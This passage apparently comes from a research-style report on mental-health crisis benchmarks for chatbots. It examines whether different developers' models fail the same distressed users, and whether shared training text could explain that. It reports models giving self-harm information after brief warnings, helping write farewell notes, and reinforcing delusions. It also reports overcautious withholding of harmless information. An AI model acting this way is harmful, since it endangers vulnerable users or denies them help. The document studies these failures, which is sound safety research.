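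Claude did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, followed by Gemini with 0.67 and DeepSeek with 0.60. ChatGPT, Llama and Grok scored below 0.5. ChatGPT expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek help in every reply but seldom gave a specific resource, and Grok never gave one. The numbers are rough, as many are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each depends on very few separate judgements. The paper also gives the Grok version as 3 in some places and 4 in another. Still, the weak spots differ more between developers here than in DistressBench.

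### The missing disclaimer

The disclaimer result in DistressBench looks like the clearest case of a shared failure. Of the 25 models, 22 met between 5.4% and 10.9% of the criteria that required the model to explain that it is not a clinician or a replacement for professional care. Muse Spark 1.2 met 84.6% of them, and two other models met more than 35%. Without those three models, Rein and colleagues could not have distinguished an industry-wide habit from a criterion that no reply could reasonably meet. Jo and colleagues had the same problem with correlated errors, which seemed to disappear when they compared only similar models.

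One model regularly includes the disclaimer, so the others very probably could too. Their developers may have decided against it, or training may have discouraged it unintentionally. In a separate test, most models could usually recognize when a reply met a criterion they had missed, but they did not prefer that reply.

It is also unclear whether omitting the disclaimer should count as a failure. The drafting instructions required a criterion from each dimension, so the draft for every conversation included a disclaimer whether or not a clinician thought the user needed it. Clinicians later removed this dimension from 49 conversations and cut it to about 5% of the total weight. A user who has just disclosed a plan to die may not benefit from a disclaimer. De-escalation is a more worrying shared weakness, because the clinicians gave it more weight and the median model missed more than half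 of it.

### Indirect questions

DistressBench mostly contains explicit distress. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026), a study of five models, the most dangerous replies often followed messages in which the user asked for information without saying why. The researchers drew 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets and sent each one to the models three times, with no other instructions. GPT-4o-mini, also one of the five models, sorted the messages into six types of crisis or "no crisis" and rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

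| Model | Harmful replies to all messages | Harmful replies to self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column looks reassuring partly because about 60% of the messages involved no crisis. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that all five models gave the most harmful or inappropriate replies to messages about self-harm, followed by suicidal ideation. GPT-5 nano is a partial exception. It got low scores on 5.26% of its replies about risk-taking, compared with 1.68% for self-harm, but the risk-taking figure represents only about three of 57 replies to 19 messages.

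Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues read the replies and found that all the models had trouble with indirect, ambiguous or information-seeking messages. The models tended to answer these neutrally and accurately, even though they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them. This resembles the recognition-action gap, but the consequences are worse because the reply itself may contain dangerous information. Grok and Llama often gave such information after a short warning. The category averages don't show how often each model failed in this way.

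GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the five models tested, which is a concern. Its ratings were within one point of the human experts' 84% of the time, while the experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time. It gave its own replies the lowest average score, so there is no sign that it favoured them.

In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported another possible blind spot. Most of the 12 models they tested, six general-purpose and six specialised in mental health, often classified violent thoughts as "no crisis". This result covers only how the models classified messages, so it doesn't show that they would have replied badly. It also isn't independent of *Between Help and Harm*, which supplied the crisis categories and messages, and whose main test set has only 21 messages about violent thoughts. At least one of those is a one-line health question that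 many people would consider harmless. If some of the test set's labels are debatable, models from different developers could all be marked wrong for the same reasonable answer.

In the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model at recognising types of crisis, but it had also supplied the labels for the main test set. If Xiong and colleagues used that set, models that classify messages the way GPT-4o-mini does had an advantage.

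Models can also share a weakness that leads them to make opposite errors. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the three directly answered any question in the highest of five risk levels, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the three middle levels. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. So one chatbot might reveal too much in response to a medium-risk question, while another might withhold harmless information when asked the same question.

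### Differences between one developer's models

Models from the same developer do not always fail in similar ways, which counts against a simple version of the idea that a developer's training data, preferences and guidelines determine how its models fail. Meta's results in DistressBench are one example, and a small test by Rosebud, which makes an AI journalling app, has more. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* covers 41 models and five one-message scenarios in which suicidal thoughts are indirect or disguised. Each model answered each scenario ten times. A reply that contained information usable for self-harm failed automatically, even if it also gave a helpline.

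| Model family | Lowest critical failure rate | Highest critical failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 40% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Grok | 0% (Grok 4.7) | 60% (Grok 3 beta and Grok 4) |
| GPT | 4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 46% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Claude | 6% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 40% (Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

Newer models generally did better, which explains much of the spread in failure rates, but there are exceptions. GPT-6 Astra failed in 18% of its replies, compared with 4% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, there were only five scenarios, so failing one of them every time produces a 20% failure rate, and a single scenario can make a new version look much safer or more dangerous than the previous one.

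Two models from one company can also fail in different ways. In *Between Help and Harm*, GPT-4o-mini often apologised, told the user it could not provide the help they needed and suggested a professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages got a middling score, often because of this formulaic response. GPT-5 nano, also from OpenAI, more often gave helplines for the user's region and simple calming techniques, which might well have helped a user who felt dismissed by GPT-4o-mini.

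### Why similar rates do not prove co-failure

For most failures, the rates in DistressBench don't show whether a second model would fail the same items as the first. Suppose that two models each fail 54% of items, as the median model does on de-escalation. Their failures add up to 108% of the items, so both models must fail at least 8% of them. Both would fail 29% of the items if their failures were independent, and 54% if their failures overlapped completely.

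More generally, if two models have failure rates a and b, their joint failure rate is at least a + b − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. The table applies these bounds to two models that both have the median failure rate, treating DistressBench's weighted rates as simple shares of items.

| Type of criterion | Each model fails | Least possible overlap | Overlap if independent | Greatest possible overlap |
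|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful suggestions | 5.5% | 0% | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| Crisis resources | 29.7% | 0% | 8.8% | 29.7% |
| De-escalation | 54.0% | 8.0% | 29.2% | 54.0% |
| Disclaimers | 91.7% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 91.7% |

For de-escalation, the possible range of overlap is too wide to be useful. When the first model fails, the second could succeed anywhere from 0% to 85% of the time. If three models each failed at the same rate as these two, there might be no item that all of them fail. For disclaimers, the two models' failures must overlap almost completely, but only because failure is so common.

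In the comparison by Santos and colleagues, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama never invited the user to keep talking, so they failed this criterion together every time. This is not excess co-failure, because four independent models that always fail would do the same. A user who switched among those four would never get the invitation, but one who switched to Claude or Grok usually would, since each gave it in about 83% of cases.

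When two models fail at different rates, the lower rate limits how often they can fail together. In *Between Help and Harm*, Grok gave harmful replies to 17.5% of self-harm messages and Llama to 4.8%. Even if Grok also gave a harmful reply every time Llama did, Llama would have avoided harm in nearly three-quarters of the cases where Grok did not. The five models tested cannot all have given harmful replies to the same message more than 1.2% of the time, because the best model's rate was at most 1.2%. These limits apply only to harmful replies, so the models could still have left out the same useful step far more often.

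Some models with equal failure rates in Rosebud's test probably failed in different scenarios. Eleven of the 41 models have a critical failure rate of exactly 20%, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1. In the hardest scenario, a user mentions losing a job and then asks a practical question that hints at suicide. In Rosebud's first round of tests, models missed the hint 86% of the time, but these two handled it correctly in all ten runs, so their failures must have come from other scenarios. Another model with a 20% rate could have failed only the hardest scenario and shared no failures with either of them.

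DistressBench compares models conversation by conversation only for blank replies. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts, apparently because a filter had blocked it. In 46 conversations, this happened in all three runs. The filter intervened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. Claude Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, replied in all 162 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 replied in all but one, so even a different model from the same developer could have provided some reply almost every time. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, so people who use the Claude app may never encounter it.

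### What the released data could show

The evidence so far suggests that models from different developers share failure modes, especially weak de-escalation, incomplete referrals and poor handling of indirect questions. None of these studies reports how often the models failed in the same conversation.

DistressBench may soon make it possible to measure how often models from different developers fail in the same conversations. Rein and colleagues plan to release half of the conversations (359), along with the criteria, every model's replies and each judge's verdicts. They are keeping the other half private so that they can detect models that have trained on the test. From the public half, anyone could build a matrix for each type of failure, with a row for each conversation and a column for each of the 25 models. For each of the 300 pairs of models, 275 of them from different developers,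 it would show the raw co-failure and whether the two models missed the same criterion.

Researchers could also use the three runs to compare asking a second developer's model with asking the first model again. The saved replies matter here because the service Rein and colleagues used has already retired several of the models. Each conversation has labels for the type of situation, the stage of the crisis and whether the distress is explicit. Researchers could use these labels to build a null model that accounts for some of the differences in difficulty.

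The sample of 359 conversations is large enough to show whether two models share common failures more often than expected by chance. If each model failed in half of the conversations, they would share about 90 failures by chance, give or take about 8, so 30 extra shared failures would stand out clearly. The rarest and most serious failures occur too seldom for a sample of this size. A typical model would recognise the crisis but offer no route to human help in only about five conversations, and two independent models would almost never do so in the same one. A handful of shared cases would be striking, but researchers would first have to rule out grading errors like those in Chen's maths test.

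Researchers could look for rarer failures in larger collections of messages. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), the preprint of the five-model study, links to its public code and data. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. For studying co-failure, the most useful addition to either would be many more conversations of the kind that models rarely but dangerously get wrong, with every model's reply to each one.

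## What tests of long conversations and consumer apps show across developers

People in crisis return to a subject, argue with a chatbot's replies and reveal more as they go, and most use an app, not an API. Tests with a single message miss much of this, so several teams have tested models in longer conversations, usually with a language model playing the user.

Longer conversations also make co-failure harder to define. When researchers send one message to 25 models, they all respond to the same text, but a simulated user reacts to each model's replies. If model A suggests calling a friend and model B doesn't, the user's next messages will differ, and after ten turns the two conversations may have little in common. Researchers can still find out whether two models fail the same user, but not whether they fail in the same conversation.

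### Transluce's simulated users

Transluce published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It includes more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants from eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok), Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The variants came out between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users have suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Many are deliberately difficult edge cases, so the failure rates don't estimate how often an ordinary user gets a bad reply.

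If the conversations were spread evenly, each variant talked to each user about four times. The average conversation had about 20 messages, ten from each side. Judge models scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which more than 30 clinical experts had helped to define and validate. To make the simulated users more lifelike, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats under agreements whose template Transluce has published.

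### Did developers fail alike and then improve together?

Transluce found that GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of their conversations. The newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%, depending on the model. Transluce also found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users with human support more often than the older ones.

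The three older models failed at rates from 69% to 82%, so high that their failures must have overlapped. Assuming the models had the same mix of users, a person with a growing delusion who tried all three would have had at least a 20% chance of having it reinforced by every one.

The newer models' failure rates are too low to guarantee any overlap. The older models clearly shared a failure mode. It is less common in the newer ones, but some developers have reduced it much more than others. The newer models' rates vary more partly because there are more of these models, and a larger group will usually have a wider range than a group of three.

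The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Transluce could test the older models only through APIs, because their developers had removed them from the apps, and people who had used them in the apps may have received different replies. Another test, *DelusionEval* (2026), which draws on real episodes of psychological harm, found that larger or newer models did not consistently show fewer of the behaviours linked to delusions.

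Performance may differ by the developer's country. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the Chinese models in Transluce's evaluation did worse overall, reinforcing delusions more and directing users to real people less. But in DistressBench, which mostly tests short exchanges, Moonshot's models scored higher than all of Anthropic's and Google's, and DeepSeek's were about level with them. The two tests used different model versions and criteria, but the contrast suggests that the Chinese models' weakness may be specific to delusions or longer conversations.

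### Help with writing about one's own death

Recent models still treat some crises as practical tasks. They will help write a story or poem about suicide, which Transluce considers a grey area, even when the details suggest that it is about the user. Helping a user prepare for death, such as by writing farewell notes to relatives, is less ambiguous, and only a few instances remained among the recent models.

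Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reported that most of the models were too willing to help with such requests even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, gave an example from outside the test. A friend had shown her fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. Details such as a real person's name and likely reaction should make a reader doubt that the story is purely fictional.

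This weakness is a good candidate for co-failure because every model could be misled in the same way. A request for help with a poem resembles thousands of harmless ones, and the warning signs may be several messages back. Models could also fail together for a defensible reason. Some people write about suicidal feelings to cope with them, and a chatbot that refused all such requests would turn these people away. If several developers have independently decided to allow this kind of writing, their models' replies would overlap even if none of the models had missed the signs.

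Axios also reported that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model may encourage the user to seek support and then still supply the farewell note. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the harmful material without that encouragement, but it makes simple tests less useful. The reply would pass a test that checks only for a helpline and fail one that checks only for harmful content. Two models could then appear to fail together on one measure and never on the other. Anyone building a failure matrix from these conversations therefore needs a separate one for each behaviour.

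### What changes inside the app

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their APIs with their consumer apps. Apart from the crisis banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps. This makes the many API tests more credible as evidence of what chatbots write. API tests are less reliable for determining whether users receive a helpline, because a banner can show one that the reply left out.

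Banners could also change how much the failures of two chatbots overlap. Suppose models A and B each leave out a helpline in 30 of the same 100 conversations. In 20 of each model's failures, the user states the danger openly, and the models share six of these. In the other ten, the user only hints at the danger, and the models share eight. If both companies add a helpline banner that appears whenever the danger is explicit but never for a hint, only the hinted failures remain, and the overlap rises from 14 of 30 failures to 8 of 10.

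| Invented example, 100 conversations | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Chance that B fails when A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the API | 30 | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| In apps with banners | 10 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Both apps are now much safer than the bare models, but each is a worse backup for the other because they share the failures that remain. This would happen only if the detectors behind the banners miss the same hints as the models. Detectors that caught different hints would make the apps' failures less alike, and other parts of the product layer could do the same. For example, the filter that probably caused Claude Fable 5's blank replies in DistressBench produced failures that two other Anthropic models almost never shared.

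Transluce's overall finding doesn't show which of these effects is stronger. To find out, researchers would need to run the same scenarios through several developers' apps and APIs and compare the overlap in each. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used a suitable design in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, but compared the chat interface with the API only for ChatGPT. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both settings, and two people graded the replies. Adding a second developer's app would show whether the product layer makes competitors' failures overlap more.

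### How risk changes as a conversation continues

Most of the tests so far count each conversation as one result, but a project called SIM-VAIL scored every turn. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results, and *Nature Medicine* later published the work as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). One author works for Microsoft AI, but the project tested no Microsoft models.

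The name refers to a loop in which a chatbot's seemingly kind behaviour reinforces the user's particular problem. For example, someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a surface is contaminated, and the chatbot reassures them. They feel better for a moment, which teaches them to ask again, and the compulsion continues. Any single reply might look fine to a grader.

Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission for a risky step. This gave 30 types of user. Each type had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge model rated the chatbot's behaviour on 39 scales, 13 of which concern mental health risk.

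Two judges built on models from different developers gave closely correlated risk scores (0.9). Both could overlook the same thing, so their agreement is limited evidence that the scores are accurate. In the preprint, one author, a psychiatrist, checked the scores. The supplement to the published version describes a validation study with a group of clinicians.

The chatbots found some users harder than others. Risk was highest with psychosis and mania and lowest with OCD. If all nine chatbots had followed this pattern equally, user difficulty could have explained most of their overlap. But they also differed in which users they handled badly:

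| Chatbot | Pattern of concerning behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Low with all types of user |
| GPT-4o | Higher with psychosis and mania than with OCD, and when users romanticised their state or planned something risky |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest when users sought emotional dependence or romanticised their state |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | High with most types of user, with a further rise for mania |
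| Llama 3.1 70B | High with most types of user |

These differences would give some users a reason to switch models. For example, someone who wants approval for a risky step might do better with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with GPT-4o. But both were relatively weak when users romanticised their distress, so switching between them might help those users less.

Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations continued, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Part of that increase may come from the simulated user, a language model instructed to stress-test the chatbot, which may have pushed harder over time. Real users can escalate too, but few are trying to make the chatbot fail.

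Other tests also suggest that chatbots do worse as conversations get longer. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and found that their safeguards weakened and that they missed clues scattered through the conversation. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that the recognition-action gap in DistressBench was also largest in conversations with several turns, although this is partly because only the last reply was graded.

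mPACT, a benchmark from the company Mpathic, uses trained psychologists instead of a language model to talk to the chatbots. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but almost all of them struggled with subtler signals, and all did worse with eating disorders. Advice also tended to get worse in extended conversations. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in how both the problem and its clients look. Even so, the results make it less likely that the weakness with subtle signals is only a product of artificial users.

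But length doesn't affect every model the same way. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models in conversations of more than 100 turns, IBTimes UK reported. Their simulated user started out curious about eccentric ideas and gradually became delusional. PC Gamer reported that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier than Claude and GPT-5.2. The safer models grew more cautious as the conversation went on, according to 404 Media.

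If this pattern holds for other users, long conversations make developers' models less alike. In the first few turns, all five models might respond acceptably to an odd but harmless idea. By the hundredth, one may have spent an hour agreeing with the user while another has become more careful. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did not fail once in Rosebud's five one-message scenarios about suicide, yet Gemini 3 Pro was in the riskier group in this long-conversation test. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests cover different dangers, but a good result in one doesn't reliably predict a good result in the other.

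Developers could also create a new shared failure by fixing an old one. Weilnhammer and colleagues found trade-offs between kinds of risk, which suggests that reducing one can make another worse. For instance, a chatbot that stops encouraging dependence might seem cold to a user who fears abandonment. If every company responded to publicity about overly warm chatbots by making its own more distant, their models could begin to fail the same lonely users, even as they reinforced delusions less often.

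### Four models, the same messages

Researchers can keep the input identical in a long conversation by writing the user's side in advance. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,160 scenarios in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. The scenarios were based on 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 user groups, which differed by age, sex and income.

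The user's messages in each scenario followed a clinical model of how the condition gets worse, from early signs to an acute crisis. Four models answered them: GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 and Euryale, a role-play model that the developer Sao10K built on Llama. This produced 8,640 conversations, with an average of about 18 turns. GPT-5-mini rated 37% of the replies as making harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as having little effect.

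The 37% is an average across four models, so it gives little information about co-failure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sorted the harmful replies into 15 patterns and looked for the situations in which these occurred. They weren't trying to rank the models. Some models made things worse in more than 70% of their replies in certain high-risk scenarios.

The design would still suit a study of co-failure well, with each user message as one row of the failure matrix. Such a study could also test whether Euryale shares more failures with Meta's model than with the other two, as it might if inherited training matters. The roughly 39,000 messages come from only 2,160 scenarios and 18 original cases, so treating each message as independent evidence would make the results look far more certain than they are.

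Each model receives identical messages, but the conversations differ because they also include the model's own earlier replies. If two models agree with a delusion at turn 3, both may do so again at turn 10 only because they did so earlier. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording the turn at which each model first makes things worse. If two models first do so after the same message, it is more likely that something in that message caused both failures.

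A written script also can't adapt to the model's replies. If a reply persuades the user to ring a sister, the next message will continue as though nobody had suggested it. The test therefore can't measure whether a model changes the conversation's direction, which may be the most useful thing a model could do. GPT-5-mini also judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so it could miss the kind of loop that SIM-VAIL was built to detect, in which the tenth reassurance is harmful only because of the previous nine. The test may also favour GPT-5, because OpenAI's models wrote the scenarios and judged the replies, and Goel and colleagues found that judge models favour models that make mistakes similar to their own.

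Simulated users who react to a model's replies avoid the problem with scripts, and researchers can still measure whether two models fail the same users. Transluce has released the data needed for this as SimMH-Chat, which contains the transcripts, the judges' results and descriptions of the simulated users. For each user, a researcher could multiply the share of conversations in which model A failed by the share in which model B failed, then average the products across all users.

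Suppose chatbots A and B each fail in 75% of conversations with the same half of users and in 25% with the other half. The estimated chance that both would fail someone who tried one and then started again with the other is (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) / 2, or about 31%, compared with 25% if their failures were independent. With only 157 users, estimates for any one kind of crisis would be rough.

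### How different are real users?

All of these results depend on how closely a simulated user resembles a real one. Jared Moore, a researcher who had worked on an earlier test of chatbots, told Tech Policy Press that he wanted to see how the problems appeared "in actual people's interactions with chatbots". He has since begun collecting and analysing real chat logs.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran Ash, an app designed for mental health support, and three versions of GPT-5 on four published sets of test prompts. They then compared Ash's results with 20,000 real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they have an interest in the finding that tests exaggerate the danger.

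In the test prompts about suicide and self-harm, reported rates of enabling or harmful content were between 0.4% and 11.27% for Ash and between 29.0% and 54.4% for the general-purpose models. The upper figures are misleading because they match the share of direct answers to the same 30 suicide questions that HealthDay described, and some of those questions are harmless. GPT-5 answered all of the lowest-risk questions and none of the highest-risk ones, which is roughly what a clinician would want. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions, so part of its apparent advantage comes from withholding ordinary information.

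A judge model checked each real conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flagged something that Ash's own detector had missed, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third decided if they disagreed. They found no case of suicide risk in which the user received no crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm after which the user received none. Those three are 0.015% of all the conversations and 0.38% of those the judge flagged, which MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* put at about 800.

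It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to real users. Stamatis and colleagues ran the test prompts on Ash's model alone, but in real use a separate detector and a banner backed it up. They also judged the real conversations by a different standard, counting a failure only when neither the app nor the model provided crisis resources. A reply that helped with a farewell note could therefore pass if a banner appeared above it. Many of the test prompts were also deliberate attempts to get harmful content, which most people in distress presumably don't make.

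Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.38% is also a minimum. Psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged, so nobody would have found a hint that both the judge and Ash's detector missed. Such a miss would be a kind of co-failure between a safeguard and the tool used to check it. In the second half of the sample, psychologists saw a conversation only if the judge flagged it in at least three of its four runs, which made subtle cases even easier to miss.

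Ash's results can't show whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have failed the same people. When someone takes a crisis to two chatbots, each developer sees only the conversation with its own. With users' consent, researchers could send the same real messages to several developers' models instead of using a simulated user. But the later messages in a real conversation respond to what the original chatbot wrote, so this test would be most reliable for each model's first reply to the opening message.

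## Shared training text and copied model outputs

Several developers' models share failure modes, which could begin as early as pretraining. If web text rarely contains a good response to some kind of distress, competing models could learn the same poor response without any contact between the companies.

### How a gap in the text could become a failure

In one invented example, a user says that their family would have less to worry about without them, then asks for help with a household budget. On the web, questions about budgeting usually lead to advice about budgeting, and pages where someone notices such a remark and asks about it are presumably much rarer. A model that learned these patterns in pretraining will tend to write the budget without asking about the remark, and so will a competitor's model that learned from the same pages.

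The same reasoning could explain why models are better at compassion than at de-escalation. Public pages about suicide often tell readers to seek professional help, but skilled crisis counselling mostly happens in private. A model's training data may therefore contain thousands of generic referrals but few conversations in which a counsellor helps someone get through the next hour.

This hypothesis makes three testable predictions. Base models, which have only been pretrained, should already have the weakness. Models should do worst when people express distress in ways that are rare in web text, such as through indirect hints or expressions specific to one culture. Models trained on different text should fail in different conversations.

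### How much text developers share

The main shared source of training text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as a foundation for training most language models. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. Developers usually filter it to remove duplicates and unwanted material, such as forums full of hate speech.

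People disclose suicidal thoughts on public pages. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to such disclosures, took 1,504 of its test posts from r/SuicideWatch, a support community on Reddit. But a filter meant to remove harmful content from training data might also remove frank posts like these, and two developers with similar filters would then have similar gaps in their data.

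Older papers from AI developers show that they trained their models on many of the same sources. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, list GPT, Llama, Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi among the models trained on parts of Common Crawl. Developers withhold such details in newer papers, possibly because of copyright lawsuits, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025).

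Researchers can measure overlap in training text only for public collections. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared several that different teams had made by filtering Common Crawl. Two of them, FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, shared 9.19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Turkish text. In Arabic, CulturaX shared 9.16 billion tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24. The overlap can also be lopsided. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, found that CulturaX contained 58% of C4's Tamil text, while C4 contained only 7% of CulturaX's.

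The largest developers keep their training collections mostly secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found that training data was one of the areas they disclosed least about. New laws have helped only a little. California now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) described OpenAI's as short and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that both are general and omit details about specific datasets.

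The European Union also requires summaries of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum standard for them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticizes many of the summaries as vague, and criticizes Google for publishing a single document for a whole family of models that differ significantly. Disclosures this general can't show whether two companies both kept the same support forum in their training data or both filtered it out.

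### Do the known failures fit?

No published crisis test appears to have included base models, so the most direct prediction is untested. The closest test used OLMo-2-32b, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of its training data. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed one more risk factor in each of seven messages, and annotated the model's 829 replies.

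OLMo nearly always expressed empathy, but it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of replies. This invitation became rarer as disclosures accumulated, and by the seventh message it was only 16% as likely as after the first. OLMo shares this weakness with the four commercial models that never gave the invitation in a comparison by Santos and colleagues, which used the same criteria. Researchers can search OLMo's training text, unlike that of the commercial models, for what usually follows a disclosure. They could also check whether its base version shows the same pattern. Judd and colleagues chose an open model partly to allow such work, but did not do it themselves.

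An experiment with DistressBench suggests that missing knowledge is not the main problem. Rein and colleagues took criteria that a model had failed and showed the model its own reply next to a clinician's reply that met the criterion. They first asked which message was better, without mentioning the criterion, and then which reply satisfied it. After weighting by the importance of each criterion, cases where the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not consider it the better message made up 85.0% of the total. Cases where it could not tell which reply met the criterion made up only 4.1%.

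If the training text had lacked the relevant information, the second figure should have been much higher. But pretraining could also teach a model what a normal reply looks like, and recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. Rein and colleagues also selected 300 conversations in which the model had preferred the clinician's reply and could explain what it did better. When they asked the model for a new reply, it met the missed criterion only 53.2% of the time. The hypothesis therefore explains the models' habits better than it explains what they know.

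The evidence on indirect distress fits the hypothesis but doesn't favour it over simpler explanations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models with simulated delusional users. The models' average score for safety interventions was 1.55 when the danger was implicit and 2.89 when it was explicit. They also confirmed delusions more in the implicit scenarios. Thin coverage in the training text could cause this, but so could the fact that hints are harder to interpret, even for people.

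In scripted conversations run by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the share of replies to early, subtle distress that made things better ranged from 26.0% to 76.4% across four models. If the models had inherited a gap from shared training text, all four would more likely have done badly. The models handled depression and suicide best, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues attribute to more extensive instruction on recognisable crises. If they are right, later training can fill at least some gaps that pretraining leaves.

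The results by topic also fit the hypothesis poorly. The three lowest-scoring topics in DistressBench were self-harm without intent to die (62.8%), distress triggered by trauma (66.1%) and loneliness (68.5%), although people write a great deal about all three online. Masked distress and cultural or spiritual crises both scored higher, although under the hypothesis they should have been near the bottom. However, DistressBench is in English and assumes American services, so it is a poor test of whether models understand distress in other cultures.

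Language seems to affect how a model rates urgency. In an example from *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), Llama 3.2 rated the urgency of one scenario in 30 languages. Human annotators rated it "high" in every language, but the model's ratings ranged from "not urgent" to "critical". Differences in the amount of training text in each language are a plausible cause, although the translations may also have changed the meaning. The example concerns crises in general, such as disasters, and covers only one model, so it doesn't show that competing models would make the same mistakes in the same languages.

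Models can also inherit weaknesses from what people write. Spiro tested three models and found that their biases across five topics closely resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's launch, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human text. But with only five topics, even a correlation that high could be a coincidence.

In a small-scale experiment, Li and colleagues trained pairs of image and language models and varied how much training data each pair shared. The more data two models shared, the more similar their internal representations of the same inputs tended to be. Giving the models more similar tasks had the same effect, and combining the two had the strongest effect. Similar representations could lead to similar failures, but Li and colleagues did not test that on conversations.

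In earlier work, models trained on separate sets of similar data still became alike. Two developers could therefore train models on entirely different pages and still end up with the same gap, because both datasets contained thousands of similar advice columns.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

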